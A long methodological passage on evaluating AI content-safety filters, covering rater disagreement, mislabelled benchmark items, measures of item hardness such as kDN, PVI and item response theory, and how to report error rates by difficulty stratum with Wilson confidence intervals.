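Differences in values are harder to deal with. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. More precise wording won't make them agree. An operator can consult people and then decide on its own policy. A filter that departs from that policy has made a mistake for that operator, even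 if many users would agree with the filter's label.

The last two causes are often hard to tell apart. The flat-Earth conversation could equally be a case of an unclear policy on misinformation, and any clarification would have to favour one group's view. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and also acknowledge that their method finds what people disagree about but not why. To find out why, a tester would still have to ask some of the raters.

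They also had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a safety data set. Any two models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the texts. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so each model had to infer much of the policy. A filter that disagrees with 15% of the recorded labels on such texts may do no worse than a second annotator.

### How disagreement varies with the text and the rater

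Most safety data sets have too few ratings per item to show how much people disagree about it. The usual number is three to five, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If 60% of people would call a text harmful, there is a 32% chance that most of a random panel of five would not. Two such panels would label the text differently about 43% of the time. With 101 raters, the chance that most would not call it harmful drops to about 2%.

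The second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each with about 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can simulate people's answers, includes a typical item. After a short exchange about whether the user is all right, the chatbot tells the user that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters were asked whether this was unsafe for any reason, including bias and misinformation, a broad question that leaves a lot to their judgment. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

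Agreement within groups of raters also varied, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. In the part with 350 conversations, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a measure that corrects for chance. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least.

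Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what makes a text contested in *PluriHarms*. They had a language model write versions of the same requests at eleven levels of harm, from 0 (completely harmless) to 1 (unmistakably harmful), and selected 150 prompts, favoring the middle levels. One hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100. They disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8, a range that extends further toward the harmful end than the harmless one. A question about which objects appear most often in academic studies of self-harm was among the most disputed.

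Features of the prompt explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' backgrounds and values explained about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings. A tester can therefore probably predict disputes better from the prompts than from the raters' demographics. But most of the variation remained unexplained, so people with similar backgrounds must often have disagreed too.

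Disputes about labels also cluster near the border in a different text task. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had the language model GPT-5.2 decide whether sentences about abortion argue for it, argue against it, or make no argument. An annotator then reviewed all 442 sentences on which the model and the recorded label disagreed:

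| Annotator's judgement | Sentences | Given a new label | New label matches the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 205 | 90 (43.9%) | 83 |
| Not borderline | 237 | 6 (2.5%) | 4 |

Part of this contrast may come from the method. The same person decided which sentences were borderline and which needed a new label, and someone who disagrees with a label will be inclined to call the sentence borderline. Pietroń and colleagues describe the review as a limited pilot and say that the sentences where the model and the label agreed would need checking too. After the review, 80% of the model's 442 apparent errors still counted as errors.

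Borderline cases don't always produce more disagreement. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested AI agents that operate phones, under a written protocol for what an agent may do without asking the user. Two experts independently classified the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or useless. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. With only 40 borderline outputs, the second figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result gives some hope that an explicit policy can reduce disputes near the border.

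### Correcting labels, scoring against ratings, or reporting disputes separately

One remedy is to review the hard stratum first. In the abortion study, a reviewer who read only the 205 borderline sentences would have found 90 of the 96 labels that the annotator changed. However, a person chose those sentences by reading them, and kDN might do worse. kDN is especially likely to miss systematic errors. If annotators labelled nearly every joke about men as harmful, these prompts would be each other's neighbours and share the same wrong label, so their kDN would be low. HaloGuard's developers believe that the benchmarks' errors are systematic in this way. A tester should therefore also review a random sample of the easy stratum.

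The reviewers should read the filter's successes as well as its failures, without knowing the filter's verdict or the recorded label. Suppose they do this for 200 hard texts recorded as harmless, of which the filter flagged 40 (the numbers are invented):

| Reviewers' decision | Texts | Filter flagged | Filter let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 150 | 18 | 132 |
| Harmful | 20 | 12 | 8 |
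| Contested | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The original false positive rate in this stratum is 40 out of 200, or 20%. On the texts that the reviewers confirmed as harmless, it is 18 out of 150, or 12%. The review also found eight harmful texts that the filter missed, which belong in the false negative rate. If the reviewers had read only the 40 flagged texts, they would have found the 12 wrong labels that inflated the false positive rate but not the eight that hid false negatives.

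A second remedy keeps the disagreement and scores the filter against all the ratings. If a share p of raters call a text harmful, a filter that flags it agrees with a share p of them, and one that lets it through agrees with 1 − p. Choosing the less popular verdict therefore costs |2p − 1|:

| Raters who call the text harmful | Cost of letting it through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |

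An ordinary score would count letting either of the first two texts through as one full error. Here, the first mistake counts four and a half times as much as the second.

A filter that gives probabilities can be compared with the ratings directly. Li and colleagues did this for WildGuard on a scale from 0 to 1. Its probabilities were off by 0.364 on average and its yes-or-no verdicts by 0.403, so the verdicts did slightly worse than random guesses, which were off by 0.386. Because the prompts were chosen mostly from the middle of the range, the comparison penalises the format of the verdicts as much as their content. If a text has a rating of 0.5, any yes-or-no verdict is off by 0.5, while a random number between 0 and 1 is off by only 0.25 on average.

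Scoring against ratings is expensive because it takes dozens of ratings per text to estimate p well. It also counts every rating as a legitimate opinion, including those from people who misread the instructions. Operators usually want to know whether the filter follows their policy, which may deliberately differ from what most raters think. This remedy is best suited to questions on which the operator wants to follow public opinion.

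The third remedy is to report contested items separately, as in the last row of the reviewers' table. The filter flagged a third of those texts, which helps an operator judge how cautious the filter is where the policy gives no clear answer. People define this group, and it is the same for every filter, unlike Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. For most safety tests, combining this remedy with a review of the hard stratum seems best. The review deals with slips, and the size of the contested group shows how much of the policy needs clarifying. Neither requires a hundred ratings per text.

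### Could an evaluator hide failures this way?

Almost any borderline text can be called contested, so an evaluator who is allowed to exclude contested texts can also exclude embarrassing failures. A developer testing its own filter would be tempted to do this, perhaps without realising it.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have faced the same problem when a new test and an imperfect reference test disagree about a patient. Using a third test to settle only these cases and then correcting the results gives biased estimates and is usually not recommended, according to the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix on the problems with this practice.

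In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, researchers ran additional tests on samples for which the panel and the comparison method disagreed. They published the findings but calculated the panel's main accuracy figures from the original, unresolved results. Evaluators of filters could do the same. Guo similarly recommends giving the accuracy on corrected labels next to the original number.

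Publishing both scores shows readers how much excluding the contested items changes the result, but they also need to know that the evaluator didn't choose those items to suit the filter. The simplest safeguard is for people outside the filter's development team to identify the contested items before anyone runs the filter. The same list should apply to every filter in the comparison, and the published table should include the results on contested items so that a reader who distrusts the list can add them back. In the invented example, counting all 30 contested texts as harmless would raise the false positive rate from 12% to 15.6%.

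Correcting labels may also matter less for choosing between filters than for estimating how often each one fails. HaloGuard's corrections raised the F1 of its smaller version from 90.9 to 95.3 and that of its larger version from 92.1 to 95.9, so the larger one stayed ahead. Guo found something similar in ImageNet-Hard, another set built from images a model got wrong. About a third of the images that came from ImageNet had no correct label. Correcting these labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

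## Do other measures of difficulty suit language better?

kDN needs a distance between texts, and for language that distance is the weakest part of the method. Most other measures of difficulty look instead at how classifiers handle an item. They depend on the choice of classifiers, which can distort a comparison between filters as badly as a poor embedding can.

### Errors, loss and forgetting

The most direct alternative is instance hardness itself, which PyHard calculates with a pool of seven algorithms. These accept only numbers, so an embedding model still has to convert each text first. But the embedding matters less here than for kDN, because a classifier can learn to ignore the coordinates that reflect topic. A tester can also pool existing safety filters, as ExpGuard does with four.

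Training loss needs only one classifier. For an item x with recorded label y, it is

loss(x, y) = −ln p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is again the classifier's probability for the recorded label. If this is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. For a single trained classifier, loss ranks items exactly as hardness does, since both depend only on p(y | x). As a measure of difficulty, researchers often average the loss over all passes through the training data. An item that the classifier learned late then scores higher than one it learned at once.

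Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a classifier forgets an item it had learned. Each time the item comes up in training, the program records whether the current classifier gets it right. A change from right to wrong is a forgetting event, so the sequence right, wrong, right, right, wrong contains two. When items are sorted by how often they are forgotten, an item that the classifier never gets right counts as forgotten infinitely often.

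On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 31% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. The counts were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. But when Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels, the network forgot the images with changed labels most often. A high count, like a kDN near 1, can therefore indicate a wrong label.

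Forgetting counts work best when a classifier sees each item many times. Developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few passes, and in three passes a classifier can forget an item at most once, which gives too few distinct values to sort a test set. An operator who buys a finished filter also can't observe its training. To measure either loss or forgetting, a tester would have to train a separate classifier and check its predictions on the test items after each pass.

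### How much a model learns from the text

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured how much a text helps a particular kind of model to predict the label. They fine-tune one copy of the model, g′, on texts and labels. They fine-tune a second copy, g, on the same labels with an empty string in place of every text, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a new item is

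PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | empty)

A high PVI means an easy item. Suppose 20% of the texts are harmful. If g′ gives a harmful text a 0.8 probability of being harmful, the text's PVI is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 bits. A harmless text that gets a 0.8 probability of being harmless has a PVI of 0, because the model could have assigned 0.8 without the text. If g′ gives a harmful text only a 0.1 probability of being harmful, its PVI is −1, because the model would have given the correct label a higher probability without the text.

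PVI thus corrects for rare classes without changing the ranking within a class, as KDNi does for kDN. Among harmful texts, it gives exactly the same ranking as the loss of g′, so a tester who reports the two error rates separately doesn't need the second model.

PVI is more useful for finding out what a model relies on. In a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the texts contained 0.724 bits of information that the language model BERT could use. When Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the total. A plainly hateful post could therefore look hard only because it lacks the usual slurs. PVI might predict the errors of other filters quite well, since they may rely on the same words, but errors on such posts would not be close to the policy's border.

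Some of the lowest-scoring items were mislabelled. For example, the ten hardest sentences in a grammar test included "Cynthia chewed.", which was labelled "ungrammatical". Ethayarajh and colleagues considered that label wrong.

### The filter's own margin

Another measure of difficulty, the distance between a filter's score and its threshold, takes even less computation. With a threshold of 0.5, a text that scores 0.55 has a margin of 0.05, and one that scores 0.98 has a margin of 0.48. This requires no label, so an operator can calculate it for live traffic. Toneva and colleagues use a related margin that does need the label. They subtract the highest raw score for any other class from the raw score for the correct class, so the margin is negative whenever the classifier is wrong.

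A text's distance from the threshold, or margin, measures how close it is to the filter's border, but a report by hardness is supposed to show how close it is to the policy's border. If a filter gives a bread recipe a harm score of 0.98, the recipe is far from the filter's border even though the verdict is clearly wrong. Dividing the results by margin would usefully show that the filter is overconfident, but not whether the recipe was a hard case. The low-margin group would also differ between filters, as the group with a middle label does. For the reasoning filter whose scores were almost all at zero or one, the margin would hardly separate any texts.

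A filter's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested filters on kinds of input that were not in their training data, such as records of an AI agent's actions. They measured expected calibration error, which groups items by the filter's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a filter is 95% confident on a group of texts and right on 60% of them, the gap is 35 points. Every public filter tested had an average gap of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Using the margin to measure difficulty would therefore mislead testers most on new kinds of input, where a warning would be most useful.

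### Asking a language model

A tester can also ask a language model how difficult an item is. Pham and colleagues had a model score public safety texts for difficulty, then sampled 1,000 training cases across the range of scores. In the 2026 study *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, 12 models rated the difficulty of each exam question from 0 to 100 relative to the students who would take the exam, once with a scoring guide and once without. Seven of the models also judged which of two questions was harder, with each pair shown in both orders to check whether the order affected their answers.

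The instruction has to specify for whom the item is difficult. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between the difficulty of mathematics problems for people and the error rates of language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most data sets between difficulty for language models and human-based measures of it. A model that has learned from human writing what people find hard may therefore be a poor judge of what is hard for a filter. For safety texts, it might also confuse difficulty with severity and rate a blunt request for a bomb as harder to classify than a polite question about fertiliser.

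Ratings may also be least accurate at the ends of the scale. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two OpenAI models' ratings of reading questions agreed with the measured difficulty but compressed the extremes. If a model rates nearly every prompt between 40 and 60, a tester can still take the highest fifth as the hard stratum, but which prompts are in it will depend on small differences in the ratings.

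### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. Examiners use one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how difficult the questions are and how able the students are. For safety filters, the students would be filters and the questions would be texts. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a filter classifies an item correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

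where θ is the filter's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A filter whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises around that point.

Take an invented item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A weak filter with an ability of 0 gets it right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.75) = 0.32. For a strong filter with an ability of 2, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.25) = 0.90. With the same difficulty and other discriminations, the results would be:

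| Discrimination | Weak filter is right | Strong filter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the strong filter does worse than the weak one. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which applies IRT to classifiers for tabular data, treats such negative discrimination as a warning that something may be wrong with the item. In a safety test, the most likely cause would be a wrong label, because good filters would disagree with it more often than bad ones. The other measures here give no such warning, since a mislabelled text can have the same loss as a hard one.

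A simpler version of IRT gives every item the same discrimination. If every filter has classified every item, it ranks the items just as a count of failures would, so it adds little. The full version is also useful when different filters have classified different items, because it puts them all on one scale.

Item response theory has the disadvantage of needing results from many filters. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used up to 192 models, and their estimates were still unstable at first. They split the models in half, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items of a safety benchmark, and used the other half to estimate the discrimination of those items again. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. After the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates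 towards ordinary values, the items kept 68%. However, these assumptions allow only positive discrimination, so the method could no longer use negative discrimination to identify wrong labels.

Comparisons of safety filters are much smaller. Zaratiana and colleagues compared seven, which is too few to estimate discrimination reliably, so a tester might as well count failures.

### Do the measures agree?

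Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, compared seven measures of difficulty on the same texts. They trained 22 classifier designs, ranging from small neural networks to BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, on two training samples for each of five tasks, producing 220 classifiers. In four tasks, the classifier predicted from a short written answer whether the writer had scored above or below the median on a scale such as anxiety or trust in physicians. In the fifth, it had to detect depression from interview transcripts.

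Training loss had a rank correlation of 0.43 with IRT difficulty, 0.42 with forgetting and 0.36 with pooled misclassification, which the researchers calculated by running PyHard on BERT embeddings. Sentence length and "boundary distance" correlated only weakly with the other measures. Cook and colleagues conclude that training loss captures a substantial part of what the more computationally demanding measures capture. PyHard typically took 45 minutes to an hour per task, while ordinary training provides the loss with almost no extra computation.

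A correlation of 0.43 is too low for two measures to be interchangeable in a report, though. If both followed a normal distribution, only about 40% of the texts in the hardest fifth by one measure would also be in the hardest fifth by the other, compared with 20% by chance. Pooled misclassification and IRT difficulty correlated even less, at 0.33. Cook and colleagues used the simple version of IRT, so both measures essentially record how badly a pool of classifiers did on each text. The pools were different, which apparently was enough to change the ranking a great deal.

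The agreement might be better for safety texts. The classifiers in this study often performed badly (every design was only about 56% accurate on depression), so much of their loss must have been noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI values from different models correlated above 0.80 on a task where the text was very informative, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on a harder one. Prompts usually contain a lot of information that filters can use, so the filters' measures of difficulty should be less noisy.

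Cook and colleagues found no notable correlation between loss and PVI, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Within a class, the two measures should rank items in the same order of difficulty. Four of their tasks split the writers at the median, so the two classes were about equally common and the correlation should have been close to −1. They say they calculated PVI from the difference in entropy between the two models' outputs. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, whatever the recorded label, and using it instead of the label's probability might explain the result. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against PVI.

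The result also isn't evidence against kDN, which the study didn't test. For the four questionnaire tasks, the study defined boundary distance as the difference between the writer's score and the median. For the interviews, it used the error rate of the automatic transcription, which is a strange substitute for closeness to a border. Neither measure uses embeddings, despite the name. A better equivalent for safety would be the difference between a prompt's average harm rating and the cutoff for calling it harmful. The PluriHarms ratings would allow this, but few safety datasets have enough ratings per text.

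Measures of difficulty disagree for images too. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, ranked images by difficulty to decide which ones to drop from a training set. When they switched from a measure based on the average margin during training to either forgetting or a third measure, between 10% and 60% of the dropped images changed, depending on how many they dropped. They point out that there are no true hardness values to show which ranking is right.

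### IRT in safety testing

Researchers have already used IRT to make safety benchmarks shorter. The two-parameter model implies that an item's information about a filter's ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The item with a discrimination of 1.5 has an information value of 0.49 for the weak filter and 0.19 for the strong one, which is already fairly certain to succeed. An adaptive test repeatedly picks the most informative item for the current estimate of ability, records the result and updates the estimate.

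*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive prompt selection on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation above 0.90. Four of the other benchmarks could reach the same standard with at least 80% fewer prompts, though on one of these, HarmBench, random prompts worked equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several individual benchmarks.

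A short test like this would be a bad basis for reporting errors by hardness. It leaves out most prompts that nearly every model handles correctly, because they don't help to rank the models. The test would therefore probably miss an error such as one filter blocking bread recipes. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that the difficulty values depend on which models they tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts.

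Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used IRT to separate the hardness of a prompt from the effects of its language. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. Their model is

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here α is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English. The prompt's hardness in English is β, the hardness that the language adds to every prompt is γ, and τ is the remaining hardness specific to this prompt in this language. For an English prompt with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, and a model with θ = 2 and δ = 0, the chance of a safe response is 0.90. If a translation adds γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.6, the chance drops to 0.74, and most of the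 drop comes from the prompt-specific τ rather than the language-wide γ.

A high τ can indicate a faulty item. In one prompt with a high value, "hot-wire a car" had been translated as "warm a car". A filter that lets the translated prompt through is probably right, but under the recorded label this is an error. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though, so most high values must have other causes. The estimates of β were very stable, with a correlation of 0.985 between two halves of the data. But the 61 configurations came from only 16 models, mostly run at four settings each, so the estimates might change more with a different group of models.

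All of these studies examined how models respond to prompts, not how filters classify them. A prompt was hard if models tended to respond badly to it, but a filter might still classify it easily. Filters can also make two kinds of error, missing harmful texts and flagging harmless ones, which probably need separate difficulty scales. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high ability on two sets of harmful requests tended to have low ability on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Zhang and colleagues found that one general ability explained most of the variation, but their prompts were nearly all harmful. On a combined scale, a filter that flags almost everything could get the same ability score as one that flags almost nothing. A tester should therefore estimate difficulty separately for harmful and harmless texts.

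The closest example to testing filters comes from education. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models grade students' answers with one of five labels. They compared each model's accuracy across five groups of answers, from easiest to hardest. On one of the two data sets, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67% of the second-hardest group correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B got almost all of it wrong. Models with similar overall scores could differ a lot in how quickly their accuracy fell as the answers got harder.

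Cong and colleagues split their 17 models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of each answer separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79, and estimates from all 17 models should be somewhat more reliable. Harder answers also tended to have more distant neighbours in an embedding, so distances between texts contained some information about difficulty.

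### What each measure requires

The main practical differences are:

| Measure | What it needs | Needs the item's label? | Depends on the tested filter? | What it can confuse with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kDN | An embedding and a labelled reference set | Yes | No | Mixed labels within a topic, wrong labels |
| Pooled misclassification | Several classifiers or filters | Yes | If it or a close relative is in the pool | Weaknesses shared by the pool, wrong labels |
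| Training loss | One classifier whose training the tester can observe | Yes | If the tester uses the filter itself | That classifier's weaknesses, wrong labels |
| Forgetting | A record of many training passes | Yes | If the tester uses the filter itself | Unusual items, wrong labels |
| PVI | Two fine-tuned copies of a model | Yes | If the copies share its base model | Missing telltale words, wrong labels |
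| Filter's own margin | The filter's scores | No | Yes | Badly calibrated confidence |
| Rating by a language model | A model and clear instructions | No | Only if the rater is related to it | Severity, difficulty for people |
| IRT | Verdicts from many filters | Yes | If it or a close relative is in the pool | Differences in strictness, and wrong labels if discrimination must be positive |

### When the tested filters define what is hard

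If a tester calculates hardness from the errors of the filters being compared, the method itself guarantees part of the result. In the study of grading, the errors of 17 models determined the groups, so the same models' accuracy had to fall, at least on average, from the easiest group to the hardest. On one data set, even the best of the five models that Cong and colleagues examined closely was right on only 16.6% of the hardest answers, less than the 20% expected from choosing one of five labels at random. Accuracy was this low because the hardest group consisted of the answers that most of the models had got wrong, so it doesn't show that the models are worse than chance at grading.

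This is a problem when some of the filters helped to define hardness and others didn't. Suppose that five filters each fail on 10% of the items, independently of each other, and that an item counts as hard if at least two of them fail on it. A newcomer that is exactly as good also fails on 10%, again independently. On average, their error rates will be:

| | All items | Hard items | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
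| Each filter in the pool | 10% | 42% | 7% |
| Newcomer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The new classifier seems to have solved the hard cases and to make a few errors on the easy ones, although it is no better or worse than the others. As with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, errors shared between classifiers would shrink the difference in practice, but reporting results by hardness would also make the new classifier look worse on easy items.

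Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how selecting hard test items with one model affects the scores and ranking of 18 language models. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the texts, removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and kept the rest as a hard set. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on it. On one task, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% on the hard set selected with the strongest model. A model tested on the hard set selected with its own base model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

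The ranking also changed depending on which model was used to select the hard items, even when Phang and colleagues ignored each model's result on the set selected with it. This could partly be noise, since scores on the hardest sets were close together. The sets selected with stronger models also contained more items that annotators disagreed on, so these comparisons depended heavily on items with doubtful labels.

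One remedy is to leave each filter out when calculating the hardness values used to judge it. In the invented example, every filter would then have an error rate of 10% on both hard and easy items. But the hard items would differ slightly from filter to filter, so the comparison would be less direct. The tester would also have to leave out closely related filters. For example, Pham and colleagues built their filter by fine-tuning a small version of Qwen3Guard, so the two may share many errors.

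A separate pool of filters from outside the comparison would keep the strata the same for every filter tested. The tester would still need to check that no tested filter shares a base model with the pool, and developers don't always disclose which base model they used. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different models could reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but not the concentration of disputed labels.

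kDN avoids this circularity because it uses no filter's verdicts. It may still predict errors less well. Pukowski and Osmani compared measures that use trained models with measures that use only properties of the data, such as the overlap between classes. On CIFAR-10, none of the second kind had a significant correlation with accuracy across the ten classes. Ten classes are very few for such a test, and measures based on models have a built-in advantage in predicting models' errors. For safety filters, a count of failures in a large and unrelated pool is probably the better predictor, while kDN is easier to defend when no such pool exists or when the developers of the competing filters would have to supply it.

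## How would a report by hardness be built and read?

After choosing a measure of difficulty, a tester still has to turn it into error rates that an operator can use. The order of the steps matters, because somebody who has already seen the results can redraw the groups until a favoured filter looks good. With kDN as the measure, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect a test set and a separate reference set, both labelled under the same policy. With a separate reference set, adding or removing a test text doesn't change the hardness of the others. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* kept a quarter of each data set for testing.
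2. Fix the embedding, the distance measure and k, and publish them.
3. Calculate the kDN of every test text from the reference set, without using the verdicts of any filter under test.
4. Choose the cut-points between the strata and publish them too.
5. Have people check the labels in the hard stratum and in a random sample of the easy one. If they change a text's label, recalculate its kDN, because the text may move to another stratum.
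6. Run the filters at the thresholds that the operator would use, and count the false positives and false negatives in each stratum.
7. Publish every rate with its count and a margin of error.

A larger k makes kDN less noisy but can bring in less relevant neighbours. Suppose that 40% of the texts in a region carry the opposite label from a given text. That text's kDN will typically differ from 0.4 by about 0.22 with five neighbours and by about 0.13 with fifteen. But if the reference set has only ten texts on the subject, at least five of the fifteen neighbours will come from other subjects.

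Cut-points should leave enough texts on both sides to estimate an error rate. Valeriano, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models from data-to patient-level*, studied 526 hospital patients with COVID and compared the hardest tenth of each class with the easiest tenth. Their groups of 26 patients were large enough to find out what made some patients hard to classify, but would be too small for a reliable error rate. If a classifier got 13 of 26 patients wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. A report on a filter must also cover the middle 80% of texts, because live traffic includes them.

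### Two filters with the same score

Take an invented test set with 1,600 easy texts and 400 hard ones. Two filters make these errors:

| | Easy texts | Hard texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Filter B | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |

An ordinary report would call this a tie. But a fifth of the test set is hard, and the operator's traffic probably has a different mixture. To estimate the error rate in traffic, we weight each stratum's error rate e by the share W of traffic that belongs to it:

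error in traffic = W_easy × e_easy + W_hard × e_hard

If 98% of the traffic is easy, filter A's expected error is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 21% = 1.4%. Filter B's is still 5%, because it makes errors at the same rate in both strata. The ranking depends on the operator:

| Hard share of traffic | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 5% |

A general chatbot might be in the first row and a service for extremism researchers in the last. The service's operator should prefer filter B, at least by this measure.

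The weights are estimates too. An operator could label 1,000 randomly chosen requests and calculate their kDN. If 20 were hard, the true share could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%, which would put filter A's expected error between about 1.3% and 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the hard texts in traffic resemble those in the test, including in the proportion that are harmful.

Evaluators can also get a figure for traffic by sampling it directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Using a similar approach, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. Sampling requires no weights, but a random sample contains few hard cases and so provides little information about them.

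### How certain is a rate?

The usual confidence interval, often called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate among n texts. It works badly for small groups and rare errors. If a filter makes no errors on 40 texts, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the filter could still fail on other texts.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

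(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With no errors on 40 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 8.8%. On the 400 hard texts, the interval is 17.3% to 25.3% for filter A, which made 84 errors, and 3.3% to 7.6% for filter B, which made 20. The difference between the filters on hard texts is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

Recent papers on evaluating AI systems largely agree about this choice. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers Wilson for yes-or-no results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the similar Agresti-Coull interval but considers Wilson reasonable too. In that paper's calculations, a 95% Wilson interval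 usually contained the true rate between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time. The lowest figure was 89%, with 11 items.

The interval is for the filter's error rate on texts it hasn't been tested on. If filter A always gives the same verdict on the same text, its error rate on these 400 texts is exactly 21%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It shows that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, which is what matters to an operator choosing a filter. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, so 400 texts made from 40 templates would need a wider interval.

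### Splitting the hard stratum by class

So far, filter B looks about four times as good as filter A on hard texts. Suppose that 100 of the 400 hard texts are harmful and the errors divide like this:

| | Missed harmful texts | False negative rate | Flagged harmless texts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 4 of 100 | 4% | 80 of 300 | 26.7% |
| Filter B | 18 of 100 | 18% | 2 of 300 | 0.7% |

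Filter B makes fewer errors because it rarely flags doubtful texts, but it misses more than four times as many harmful texts. The total error rate doesn't show this because most of the hard texts are harmless.

A similar effect occurs in real data. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied what European law should require when it asks platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified almost 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would have been right 94.1% of the time.

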